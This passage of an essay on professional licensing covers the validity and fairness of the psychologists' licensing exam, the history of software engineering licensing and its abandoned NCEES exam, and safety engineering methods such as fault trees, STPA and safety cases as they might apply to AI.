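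This procedure keeps the exam close to the work psychologists do, but it cannot establish whether that work is effective. A careful job analysis of American physicians in 1830 would have given heavy weight to bleeding, and the question writers would all have been experts in it.

### Scores and later competence

Researchers know more about who passes the licensing examination than about how well they practise afterwards. In 1997, *Score on the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology* reported higher scores among graduates of smaller clinical programmes with more faculty per student. Ortiz and Callahan (2022), in *Association of Doctoral Training Data with Scores on the Examination*, found no significant link between scores and hours of clinical training, the number of assessment reports written, or publications. Scores were weakly linked to some self-rated competencies, and the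 link with managing organisations was negative. Self-ratings are a poor measure of skill, and a sample of people who completed their training probably contains few very low scorers, so the study could have missed a real connection. None of this research measured whether patients of high scorers recovered more often.

The standard reply from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) is that the testing profession's own guidelines require evidence that a licensing exam's content matches the knowledge a practitioner needs, but not that the exam predicts performance in a particular job. That is reasonable, since people who fail can't practice and their performance can't be measured. But it leaves the public without evidence of whether the exam predicts performance.

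The gap matters more because the exam excludes some groups far more often than others. Sharpless (2019), in *Are Demographic Variables Associated with Performance on the Examination for Professional Practice*, obtained the records of 4,892 applicants in one populous state. On their first attempt, 38.5 per cent of Black candidates and 35.6 per cent of Hispanic candidates failed, against 14.1 per cent of white candidates. Song rightly answers that unequal results do not prove bias, and reports that reviewers analysed over 3,000 questions, flagged 87 and removed 12, half of which had favoured the majority group. But such checks normally compare candidates with similar total scores to see whether a question is unusually hard for one group. They would miss a fault that ran through the whole exam, such as rewarding academic polish that does not benefit patients.

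### The fight over the second part

ASPPB had long accepted that a test of facts was not enough, and it began work on a separate skills exam in 2008. In October 2022 it announced that every jurisdiction would have to use this second exam from January 2026. ASPPB (2023) argued that each therapist still needed to demonstrate competence, even during a shortage of therapists.

The critics mostly agreed with testing skills but doubted that this exam did so. In *The Enhanced Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology*, Callahan, Bell and colleagues (2020) credited ASPPB with surveying practitioners and writing questions to fit the results, but noted that it had published no analysis of whether the questions measured the intended six separate competencies or general cleverness. They also reported ASPPB's position that it had no duty to assess whether the exam was suitable for its purpose.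 A 2021 California audit found that psychologists liked the scenario questions, but concluded that supervisors might already assess the same skills during training.

In June 2024, the Texas regulator complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the mandate broke antitrust law. The Texas Tribune's *Board cancels costly psychologist licensing exam after pushback led by Texas* (2024) reported the extra fee as $450. Psychotherapy Notes' *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP* argued that there was a conflict of interest because the state boards that buy the exam also make up the association that sells it. ASPPB paused the mandate on 22 October, and Texas withdrew its complaint on 4 November. ASPPB turned to the single combined exam.

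In May 2025, California's psychology board wrote to ASPPB that the validity of the skills content remained a concern. *Executive Officer's Report* (Burke, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which the board complained that a sample question gave too little context for a clear answer. Judgement depends on details, and a question short enough for a computer test may leave out the ones that decide the case. But a question that supplies every relevant detail doesn't test whether a psychologist would notice them unaided, as practice requires.

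According to the California Board of Psychology's *Notice of Licensure Committee Teleconference Meeting and Agenda* (2026), candidates will try the combined exam in March and April 2027. Texas is seeking bids for its own exam, which needs the legislature's approval and could not start before 2029. California considered doing the same but found the cost prohibitive. Relying on supervisors, as the Californian auditors suggested, would cost less than either exam, but a supervisor who has worked with a trainee for a year may be reluctant to fail her.

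### Do some therapies work better than others?

When Connecticut passed its law, nobody had good evidence that psychotherapy worked. In 1952 the British psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that about two-thirds of neurotic patients improved within two years whether or not they had psychotherapy. His comparison groups were poor, but his opponents had no trials to refute him.

In 1977, the year of Missouri's law, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results, that covered 375 studies. On average, treated people scored 0.68 standard deviations better than untreated people, so the typical client ended up better off than about 75 per cent of the untreated group. Differences between the schools were small. Bruce Wampold and colleagues (1997) compared only treatments that therapists seriously intended to work, and estimated that the true difference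 between them was at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and perhaps zero. Psychologists call this rough equivalence the "dodo bird verdict", after the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which everyone wins a prize.

Eysenck called the 1977 analysis "mega-silliness" because it mixed bad studies with good. A better objection is that an average across all complaints can hide differences between therapies for a particular complaint. Jedidiah Siev and Dianne Chambless (2007) found that cognitive-behavioural therapy, which works on a patient's thoughts and habits, worked better than relaxation training for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety. David Tolin (2010) found that cognitive-behavioural therapy did better than psychodynamic therapy, the descendant of psychoanalysis, for anxiety and depression. Defenders of the dodo bird verdict reply that researchers tend to get better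 results for the therapy they believe in.

Small trials can also make therapies look equally effective when they are not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group, and most comparisons of two therapies have had far fewer. Pooling trials helps only if they were designed to answer the same question. The safest conclusion is that the schools get similar results for depression, while treatments that make patients face what they fear work better for some anxieties, including the fear of lifts.

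How a state should license psychotherapists depends on whether the rival schools do equally well. If they do, the state can tolerate all of them without much harm to patients, but it has no reason to credit the results to any school's theory. If they differ, the licensing exam should test which therapy suits which complaint, and a licensed psychologist who ignores those differences gives worse care with the state's approval.

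### Agreement on the diagnosis

Matching therapies to complaints also requires therapists to agree on the complaint. American clinicians diagnose from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which codifies each disorder as a checklist. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest.

Before the fifth edition appeared in 2013, Darrel Regier and colleagues tested its diagnoses at eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and made their diagnoses without knowing each other's. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

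κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they chose those patients at random, both would say yes to about 9 patients and no to about 49, so they would agree on about 58. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. The figure of 70 per cent makes their agreement look better than it is, because they agree on only 15 of the 30 patients whom each calls depressed.

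Regier and colleagues found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, almost the same as in this example. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67, which in the example would mean agreeing on about 23 of the 30.

Some of the disagreement may come from patients, who can feel different a week later or tell a second interviewer something new. The trial also used ordinary clinicians and complicated patients, whereas earlier studies with higher figures often used scripted interviews. But patients see ordinary clinicians, so the low figure is the relevant one for licensing. An exam question can state that a man has lost interest in everything and sleeps badly, then ask for the diagnosis. In practice, a clinician has to decide whether an exhausted new father has lost interest or just has no time, and candidates who gave the same exam answer can disagree about that.

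### What the licence guarantees

Clients can rely on a licensed psychologist to have substantial training. Song lists the usual requirements as a doctorate, at least 3,000 hours of supervised experience and the exam. The psychologist has studied ethics and general psychology, and should know, for example, when a duty to report child abuse overrides confidentiality. A board can also revoke the licence. *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions* found that 87 per cent of Kentucky's disciplinary cases over 23 years involved unprofessional conduct, though it also accuses the board of inequitable treatment.

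The licence does not guarantee that a psychologist uses a treatment that has outperformed a rival, or that her patients improve. It also does not reserve all therapeutic conversation for psychologists. Other licensed professions offer psychotherapy. At a Californian committee meeting in January 2026, a speaker said that some candidates who could not pass the exam were becoming life coaches, who need no licence.

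Supporters of licensing argue, as Justice Field did about physicians, that clients cannot judge competence for themselves. *State Regulation of Psychologists* adds that clients may not realise when a therapist has harmed them, and can rarely win a lawsuit because it is hard to prove that the therapist caused the damage. These arguments do not depend on which school is right. A rule against sleeping with patients protects a psychoanalyst's client as well as a behaviour therapist's. A psychologist with medical colleagues and some training in biology may notice that a client's apparent depression looks like a thyroid disorder.

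Opponents reply that the public takes the licence to mean more than this. Rogers complained in 1973 that there were as many certified charlatans as uncertified ones. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *House of Cards* (1994) that the profession had built its authority on claims of expertise that research did not support. A small experiment by Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley (1979) lends his argument some support. They assigned anxious or depressed male students either to experienced therapists or to college professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen for their warmth. On average, the two groups of students improved about equally.

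The experiment had only about fifteen students in each group and excluded severe illness, where untrained help is most dangerous, so it gives little reason to abolish licences. It gives more reason to stop treating a doctorate and a pass mark as proof of therapeutic skill. The protection seems worth having for ethics and basic competence, but a licence gives psychologists the same standing whether their methods have good trials behind them or none. The woman who is afraid of lifts can check the state register to see that her psychologist is licensed, but she has to ask him whether the treatment will involve a lift.

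## Software engineering and its abandoned licensing exam

Psychologists seeking a licence had to overcome the objections of psychiatrists, but in software engineering, the design and construction of large or important computer programs, a leading objection came from inside the field. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and practitioners, held that nobody yet knew enough for a licence to mean much. The engineering boards went ahead anyway, and a national licensing exam opened in 2013 but closed in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. The exam's failure may have had little to do with ACM's objection, though the two look like cause and effect.

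### Texas and the title of engineer

Since 1937, Texas had allowed only licensed professional engineers to use "engineer" as a professional title. By the 1990s many programmers called themselves software engineers, and Microsoft was awarding a certificate with "engineer" in its name. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers added software engineering to the branches of engineering it licensed.

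The board had no software exam, so it relied on a waiver, open to every kind of engineer, that let people with 12 or 16 years' experience (depending on their degree) skip the usual exams in return for more references and closer scrutiny. By May 2002, 44 people held a Texas licence with software as their speciality. Two professors at Rice University in Houston wrote that year, in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, that licensing had had "practically no effect" on the industry or on teaching. They reported that none of their students had asked about it and that, to be safe, they had renamed their "software engineering" course "software construction".

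### Writing down what software engineers know

Texas asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help decide what a licensing exam should contain. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. One of their projects was the Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), which a team at the University of Quebec at Montreal managed.

*The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (Bourque, Dupuis and colleagues, 1999), the team's progress report, argues that licensing requires codified knowledge, because without a broad consensus on what the discipline contains, nobody can validate a licensing exam, set a curriculum that prepares people for it, or accredit that curriculum.

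The team produced a guide to the knowledge because its members thought the knowledge itself already existed in books and standards. The 1999 draft divided the subject into ten areas, such as requirements (what the program must do), design, testing and maintenance. Each area listed topics, with references to the chapters or papers that explained them. The team included only "generally accepted" knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies to most projects most of the time and whose value most of the field recognises. It left out new research and specialised methods that suit only certain kinds of software.

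The team also proposed defining knowledge as generally accepted if it belongs in the study material for a licensing exam that graduates would take after four years of work. This definition doesn't help anyone determine whether the field agrees on enough to hold such an exam.

The degree of consensus behind the guide is disputed. Thirty-four experts reviewed the first breakdown of topics, and hundreds of people reviewed later drafts. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* (2003), Cem Kaner, a lawyer and professor of software engineering, reported that 340 people eventually voted on the guide and just over 300 approved it. He thought this proved very little, because the voters were a tiny part of the occupation and some of them stood to profit from exam-preparation courses or from selling the heavily documented methods that the guide favoured. Practitioners had mostly declined to adopt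 those methods, and he feared that a licensing exam would impose them.

Two teams, each writing a payroll program, can illustrate his complaint. One writes a complete specification, gets the client to sign it, and plans the tests before anyone writes code. The other shows the client a small working piece every fortnight and changes the plan as it goes. In 2003, experienced people defended both approaches, so an examiner who asked what the team should do first would have had to take sides. But both teams would agree on which inputs test every branch of a function that calculates overtime pay. Software engineering was preparadigmatic in some topics and quite settled in others. An examiner could have written a fair exam on the settled topics, but it might not have covered what makes software dangerous.

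### ACM's objection

In May 1999 ACM's governing council said that licensing software engineers was premature and would not be effective against poor quality and unreliability. According to ACM (2002), the association remained committed to developing a core body of knowledge. A year later ACM concluded that its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society was now mainly serving the Texas board, and it withdrew in June 2000.

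*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column explaining the council's position, reports that ACM's advisory panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license anyone. The board replied that it wanted to assure public safety. The panel then looked for a test that would show that anyone who passed was qualified to write programs that would never endanger the public, and agreed that none existed. "We do not have building codes for programs," the column says. An engineer who signs the drawings for a floor can check the load, the span and the strength of the steel against a published code, but in 1999 nobody could check a million lines of software in an equivalent way.

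The panel split over whether ACM should help states license software engineers. Some members thought states would license them whatever ACM did, and wanted to help them do it well. Some also hoped licensing would push the field to mature. Most thought ACM's help would falsely reassure people that somebody knew how to make software safe.

Dennis Frailey, who worked with the Texas board on its rules, pointed out in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that no licensed occupation could meet a standard of *never* endangering the public. He also wrote that neither a degree nor a mathematical proof of correctness guarantees anything, and that medical licensing "certainly improves the odds" of competent care without ensuring it. Improving the odds is the right standard, but Frailey offered no evidence that a software exam would meet it, and the history of the American medical boards only weakly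 supports his "certainly".

His more interesting argument was that licensing forces a field to define and codify itself. The American medical boards did something like this when they refused graduates of schools that had not modernised. Vincelli (2019), in *Can Licensing Adapt to Emerging Disciplines?*, adds that new branches of engineering need licensed people more than old ones do, because the work is exploratory and changes fast, yet degrees and exams take years to catch up. The paper cites 5.4 million reports of problems with medical devices over a decade, including 83,000 deaths. Those figures show that devices can do harm, but not how many failures a licensed engineer would have caught.

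### Safety-critical software

ACM also asked a task force to consider safety-critical software, which can injure or kill people when it fails. John Knight and Nancy Leveson led the task force, and its members included an expert on approving aircraft software, a vice president of a company that made medical implants, and Kaner. They unanimously concluded that licensing would be neither practical nor effective. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) explains their reasons.

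The task force denied that an agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge existed for safety-critical software. SWEBOK did not supply one, because its committee included only "generally accepted" knowledge and explicitly excluded the specialised knowledge that such systems need. Most programmers never write the control software for a radiotherapy machine, so the methods for making it safe counted as specialised. The states wanted to license software engineers because some software is dangerous, but the guide meant to support the exam left out the knowledge specific to dangerous software. This is the hardest of the task force's points to answer. Knight and Leveson added that researchers had scientifically evaluated relatively few software engineering techniques, so a committee choosing among them would have to rely mostly on opinion.

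The existing engineering exams also suited programmers poorly. A candidate for an engineering licence normally takes an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering near the end of a degree, works for four years, and then takes an exam in a speciality. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the strength of materials. American medical boards had avoided disputes between rival schools of medicine by examining everyone in anatomy, which all doctors shared and needed. The fundamentals exam tested knowledge shared by people who design bridges and engines, but a programmer could be excellent without knowing any of it. Many good programmers had no computer science degree, let alone an engineering degree.

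Knight and Leveson also doubted that a multiple-choice exam could test skill in this work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the American engineering exams, had dropped questions that needed a marker's judgement after candidates challenged their marks. Every question now had to have one demonstrably right answer. This made marking consistent, but candidates could not explain their answers. A designer who learns that nurses keep silencing the alarm on an infusion pump, for example, could make it sound less often, change the tone, or redesign the pump so that the fault no longer occurs. A good examiner would want to hear her reasons for choosing one of these.

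Even a good exam might have protected few people. Nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for companies or the federal government, and these employees write almost all safety-critical software. Licences usually listed only the title "Professional Engineer" and left holders to judge which kinds of engineering they were competent to practise. Where the law did require a licence, often only the person who approved the final design needed one.

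The task force also worried about the courts. American judges had refused to recognise malpractice by programmers, partly because programming was not a licensed profession. Licensing would bring in the customary care standard, which judges professionals by the accepted practice of their field. (The legal scholar Bryan Choi later examined how this standard might apply to software.) Lawyers, jurors and insurers would then help to decide what accepted practice was. Kaner expected them to use SWEBOK, so an engineer who used a better method than the guide's would be taking a legal risk. A later edition of SWEBOK partly supports him. *Software Engineering Professional Practice*, its chapter on professional conduct, advises engineers that they can answer a charge of negligence by showing that they followed standards and generally accepted practices.

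### The case for licensing anyway

Donald Bagert, who had sat on the Texas board's software advisory committee, argued that if software people stayed out of the licensing discussion, electrical engineers would write the exam. He recalled that the board had at first seemed to regard software as part of electrical engineering, and that it changed its mind after software people joined the discussion. He did not claim that the existing exams suited software engineers, and he thought the fundamentals exam would remain an awkward fit even after somebody wrote a software exam paper. Bagert had met about three-quarters of the Texans with software licences and thought well of them, but most had presumably been licensed through the waiver, so their quality is little evidence of what an exam would do.

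David Parnas, a computer scientist who worked in Canada, thought the field did know enough to be regulated. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), he blamed most software failures on programmers who had never heard of simple, well-accepted design principles, or who knew them but lacked the discipline to apply them. If he was right, a test of those principles would have caught some of the programmers responsible.

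Yet Parnas was unhappy with the licensing that Canada already had. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists. Most had trained in other branches of engineering, and few in computer science. He wrote that unqualified people with licences were still likely to do harm until somebody identified a core body of knowledge and made it compulsory. He was closer to ACM on the need for settled knowledge than his support for licensing suggests. Unlike ACM, he thought computer scientists should settle that knowledge instead of spending their energy fighting the engineers.

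Two decades later Parnas had changed his mind about the method. In *Software Engineering* (2021), he wrote that attempts to write a body of knowledge for software "seem doomed to fail" because the field is too large, changes too fast and depends too much on particular tools. He proposed listing the capabilities an engineer must have instead. One plausible capability is dividing a program into parts so that one can be changed later without changing the others. An examiner could give a candidate an unfamiliar program, name a likely change, and ask her to redraw the boundaries. The principle is abstract and has lasted for half a century, while the tools programmers use to apply it keep changing. Parnas had made a similar point in *Software Engineering—Missing in Action* (2011), writing that engineers learn basic mathematics and science so that they can understand new technology.

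Parnas's proposal improves on a list of facts, but it does not resolve the disagreement. He himself says that the failure to agree on the required capabilities has made it impossible for licensing authorities to do their jobs.

Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, wrote against licensing in 2005 and later chaired the committee that produced the national exam. In *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014), he credits his change of mind partly to Bagert and Frailey and partly to Paul Starr's history of how American doctors gained their authority. Laplante thought software was following a similar course. He also defended the fundamentals exam, arguing that someone who writes software for a water-treatment plant may well need fluid mechanics, and that anyone else could learn the unfamiliar topics in a review course because they made up only a small part of the exam.

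American doctors were also licensed before their training was adequate, so the medical parallel is a good reply to the charge that licensing software engineers was premature. But it is a poor basis for predicting whether the licence would be widely adopted. Doctors organised to win their licensing laws and had rivals to exclude, while one of the main computing societies was campaigning against the software engineering law and software companies were content to choose their own staff.

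### Building the exam

In 2008 the Texas board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) formed a consortium and asked NCEES for a software exam. They had to show that software engineering was a distinct discipline, that universities were teaching it in accredited degrees, and that at least ten states would use the exam. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) reports that Texas stopped licensing software engineers in 2009 to wait for the exam. NSPE instead says that Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006 and that candidates then had to take another discipline's exam.

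Laplante and his colleagues describe in unusual detail how a licensing exam is developed. This one began with a job analysis like the one behind the psychologists' exam. In September 2010 a committee of software professionals listed 138 activities that software engineers perform and 48 kinds of knowledge or skill they need, starting from an earlier analysis for a voluntary IEEE certificate. Twenty-two practitioners tried out the resulting questionnaire, and in November the organisers sent it to 6,096 email addresses, of which 4,386 worked. They received 323 completed replies, about 7 per cent of the working addresses, and only 64 of those came from licensed engineers.

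Respondents rated each item from 0 (no importance) to 4 (very important) for a newly licensed engineer with four to six years' experience, who must practise in a way that protects public health, safety and welfare. An item needed an average of at least 2.50 to qualify, equivalent to half the respondents calling it important and half moderately important. 44 of the 48 kinds of knowledge and 108 of the activities qualified. The committee could keep an item that fell just short if it gave written reasons, and it kept four.

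It then turned the results into a specification, which fixes how many questions each subject gets. The committee members compared the respondents' suggested weights with their own estimates and argued until they settled on a final set.

| Subject | Average weight respondents suggested (%) | Weight the committee chose (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 14.4 | 17 | 14 |
| Design | 15.9 | 14 | 11 |
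| Construction | 13.6 | 11 | 9 |
| Testing | 13.6 | 12 | 10 |
| Maintenance | 8.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Configuration management (keeping track of versions) | 7.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Engineering processes | 9.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 8.0 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety, security and privacy | 9.8 | 14 | 12 |

Individual respondents disagreed much more than the averages suggest. One would have given design 1 per cent of the exam and another 50 per cent. On average they gave safety, security and privacy less than a tenth of an exam meant to protect the public, and the committee raised that share to a seventh. Other subjects also mattered to safety, since bad requirements or poor testing can kill people, but the twelve questions on safety, security and privacy had to cover everything from medical devices to stolen passwords.

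Before anyone wrote questions, the committee linked each kind of knowledge to the activities that used it. Knowing how to draw out a client's requirements, for example, was linked to identifying everyone the system would affect. Question writers could then base each problem on work that engineers do. The finished exam had 80 multiple-choice questions and lasted eight hours, and candidates could bring their books.

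Examiners also have to set a pass mark. In one common method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, experienced practitioners imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that she would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for an 80-question paper average 65 per cent, the pass mark is 52. That number depends on whether the judges picture the same candidate, even though it looks objective.

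This work produced a sounder exam than the sceptics of 1999 might have expected, and it appeared to answer ACM's charge that there was no agreed knowledge to examine. The agreement was weaker than it looks, though, because practitioners who all consider testing important may disagree about how much testing a pacemaker needs. Laplante and his colleagues concede that most of their addresses came from IEEE lists, that ACM members might have answered differently, and that opponents of licensing may have ignored the survey. Like the psychologists' job analysis, the survey could not establish that the respondents' methods worked.

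### How quickly the questions go stale

Knight and Leveson objected that a typical three-year cycle for revising an exam was too slow for computing. The cycle may be even longer. In an article on the civil engineering exams, the construction-industry magazine ENR reports that NCEES generally updates its specifications every five to seven years. If the software exam had followed that pattern from its first sitting, candidates in 2019 could still have been taking an exam based on a 2010 survey.

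How much this matters depends on how fast the knowledge becomes outdated. If a tenth of the questions still current became obsolete each year, about 38 of the 80 would be obsolete after six years, and a candidate might do better if she had learned nothing since graduating. At 2 per cent a year, the number would be about nine, and the examiners could replace them as they went along. Questions about the commands of a particular programming tool may become obsolete at the faster rate, while questions about which inputs would test every branch of a function do so at the slower one.

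The history of SWEBOK suggests that its headings, at least, last well. Requirements, design, construction, testing and maintenance have been knowledge areas since the 1999 draft, which had ten areas in all. The fourth edition, which the IEEE Computer Society published in 2024, has eighteen, including new ones for software architecture, operations and security. But by the time security got its own area, criminals had already made it a daily concern for most people who write software. An exam that followed the guide closely would also have been late to cover security.

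The National Research Council, which advised the American government on science and engineering, considered the same problem in its 2013 report *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* It recommended that the government professionalise a cybersecurity occupation only when its characteristics are well defined and stable, its workers show shortcomings that professional standards could remedy, and the benefits outweigh the costs. The costs it counted include the risk that a standard will be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it, and the risk that people will stop learning whatever the standard leaves out.

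The council applied its criterion to particular occupations, not to cybersecurity as a whole, and that approach seems right for software too. The work of recovering deleted files for use in court is fairly stable, because courts care how the examiner handled the evidence, whatever device it came from. But the work of finding unknown weaknesses in new products changes whenever the products do. A single exam for both occupations would either be too vague or go out of date too quickly.

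A government that follows this criterion and waits for an occupation to become stable may also leave the public unprotected during the years when practitioners know least, which is when Vincelli thinks they most need supervision.

### Eighty-one candidates

The exam opened in April 2013 with 12 candidates, six of whom passed. It attracted 81 candidates over its first five annual sittings, and another 19 people registered for April 2018, according to NCEES. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its directors voted to discontinue the software engineering exam after the April 2019 sitting.

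It is hard to run a good exam with so few candidates. Examiners judge how difficult a question is by how many candidates get it right. If six out of twelve do, the true share among similar candidates could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent, so the examiners could barely tell whether the question was hard or easy.

The exam does not seem to have failed because the field's knowledge was unsettled, so its end is not good evidence that ACM was right. If too little knowledge had been agreed, the committee should have had trouble settling the specification, or states should have refused to use the exam. Neither happened. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) mentions that NCEES had earlier dropped its aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramics exams. Aeronautical engineers have some of the best-tested theory in engineering, so settled knowledge evidently does not guarantee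 that an exam will attract candidates.

The exemption for company employees explains why licences are common in some branches of engineering and rare in others. Knight and Leveson found that about 40 per cent of American civil engineers were licensed in 2001, but only about 10 per cent of electrical engineers. Laplante wrote in 2014 that licensing was mandatory for certain software engineers in 40 states, but added that very few software professionals would need the licence and that some of the people who objected to it probably did not need one.

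Working for companies cannot fully explain why so few people took the software exam, because chemical engineers also work mostly for companies, and 317 of them took their exam for the first time in April 2017. The software exam had 15 first-time candidates that month, fewer than agricultural and biological engineering, with 37, or naval architecture, with 55. Chemical engineers pass through a system in which some of them are expected to become licensed, but most software graduates never entered that system. Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, told NSPE that people who did not take the fundamentals exam were unlikely to take the later one, and that it was "tough to get people to take the exam" when state boards were not regulating the work.

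Miller's last point is close to Parnas's explanation. Civil engineers get licences because cities will not approve certain drawings without a licensed engineer's seal. Parnas calls such a rule demand-side legislation and considers licensing almost inconsequential without it. Software had no such rule. Vincelli notes that the Food and Drug Administration did not require or even encourage an engineer's seal on medical device applications, so hiring a licensed software engineer gave a company no advantage with the regulator.

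Canada shows that protecting a title does little when people without a licence can still do the work. In July 2022 all its provincial and territorial engineering regulators signed a joint letter about the use of "software engineer" and similar titles, which Engineers Canada says the law reserves for people with a licence. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) points out that the regulators do not control the work uniformly. A company can usually hire someone without a licence for the same job and call her a developer. Alberta dropped the restriction on "software engineer" at the end of 2023, after technology companies complained.

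The lack of legal demand therefore explains the low number of exam candidates better than the state of the knowledge does, though the two may be connected. A legislator who wants to require a seal on the software for a train's brakes has to say what the seal certifies, and the signatory needs something to check the software against. The problem ACM raised in its remark about building codes may partly explain why nobody passed such a law, but resistance from employers could explain it just as well. Parnas expected some employers to dislike staff who must put public safety before profit, and opponents in Texas had warned that licensing would drive companies out of the state. Because no state required the seal for any kind of software, there is no way to tell how many candidates such a law would have produced.

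Parnas cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, as an example of the harm bad software can do. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. The program did roughly what its specification required, so the worst mistakes came earlier, when engineers decided what it should do and judged how much damage a wrong reading could cause. Requirements were the largest subject on the abandoned exam, and a question about relying on one sensor would have been fair. But the people who wrote that software worked for companies, so most states would not have required them to take the exam.

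Nobody found out whether the engineers who passed went on to write safer software. If half of all candidates passed, as at the first sitting, then about forty engineers passed in the five sittings before NCEES made its decision. With so few engineers, working on different products in different states, even a large difference in their work would have been very hard to detect.

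## Safety engineering and how far it applies to AI

Engineers had spent about forty years writing down how to find the dangers in missiles, chemical plants and reactors when Knight and Leveson's task force decided that no agreed body of knowledge existed for safety-critical software. Safety engineers look for the ways a system could hurt people, reduce the risk and document the result. Much of what they know is codified well enough to be tested in an exam. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland, for instance, certifies functional safety engineers who have a few years' experience, take a course and pass an exam. Most employers can hire someone without the certificate, and nobody seems to have compared the later work of people who passed with that of people who failed. AI companies have begun to borrow safety engineers' methods, but some of these depend on facts about valves and sensors that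 are not true of AI models.

### What a safety engineer can be examined on

Safety engineering starts with hazard analysis. An engineer lists the hazards, meaning the states of a system that could lead to harm, then works out what could cause each one and how bad the harm would be. At a paint factory with a tank of flammable solvent, the obvious hazard is an overflow.

A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to its causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. They joined causes with an AND gate if all of them had to happen, and with an OR gate if one was enough. For example, an AND gate would join the causes of a solvent tank overflow if the tank could overflow only when its inlet valve stuck open, the automatic shut-off failed, and the alarm did not bring an operator in time.

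| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve sticks open during the year | Maintenance records | 0.1 |
| Automatic shut-off fails when needed | Test records | 0.01 |
| Alarm stays silent | Test records | 0.01 |
| Operator does not react in time | Results of drills | 0.09 |
| Alarm route fails (silent OR no reaction) | 1 − (0.99 × 0.91) | 0.099 |
| Tank overflows (valve AND shut-off AND alarm route) | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.099 | 0.0001 |

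The factory can expect an overflow about once in 10,000 years if the failures are independent. Suppose that a stuck level sensor causes half of the shut-off's failures and half of the silent alarms, and that the company connects both devices to one sensor to save money. A stuck sensor, with a probability of 0.005, then disables both protections at once. The chance that both fail when needed rises from about 0.001 to 0.0055, and the factory can expect an overflow about once in 1,800 years, even though every part is as reliable as before. An examiner can give candidates the wiring diagram to test whether they notice the shared sensor.

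Functional-safety standards set out how reliable a protective device has to be. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. A device that rarely has to act, such as the shut-off, reaches level 1 if it fails between one in ten and one in a hundred of the times it is needed, and each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten. ISO 26262 adapts the approach to cars. Software does not wear out as a valve does, so the standards mostly prescribe how to develop it, with stricter methods at higher levels. A candidate can learn which methods belong to which level, but the belief that they produce safer software still rests heavily on expert opinion, as Knight and Leveson complained.

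Leveson also thought that fault trees missed accidents in which no part breaks, such as the crashes of the 737 MAX, where the flight-control software roughly met its specification. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four steps of her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). First, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards behind them. Second, she draws a diagram of who or what gives orders to what, and what feedback comes back. Third, she asks how each order could be unsafe. At the paint factory, an order to close the inlet valve could be missing when the tank is full, harmful in itself (it might starve a pump, which overheats), late, or cancelled too soon. Fourth, she works out how each of these could happen. For example, the operator might not give the order because her panel already shows the valve as closed, even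 though the panel has only registered that the signal went out.

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though causes are easier to spot after an incident. An examiner can check whether a candidate considered all four kinds of unsafe order, but would find it much harder to mark whether she would have thought of the misleading panel. Mylius expects a systematic method would also let language models do more of the analysis. That may be good for safety, but Wilensky would have seen it as a bad sign for anyone hoping to build a profession on STPA.

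All this material can go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that it has met that goal. The factory might claim that an overflow is unlikely enough because three separate things would have to go wrong, and attach the test records as evidence. A good reviewer would then test that claim by asking about the sensor.

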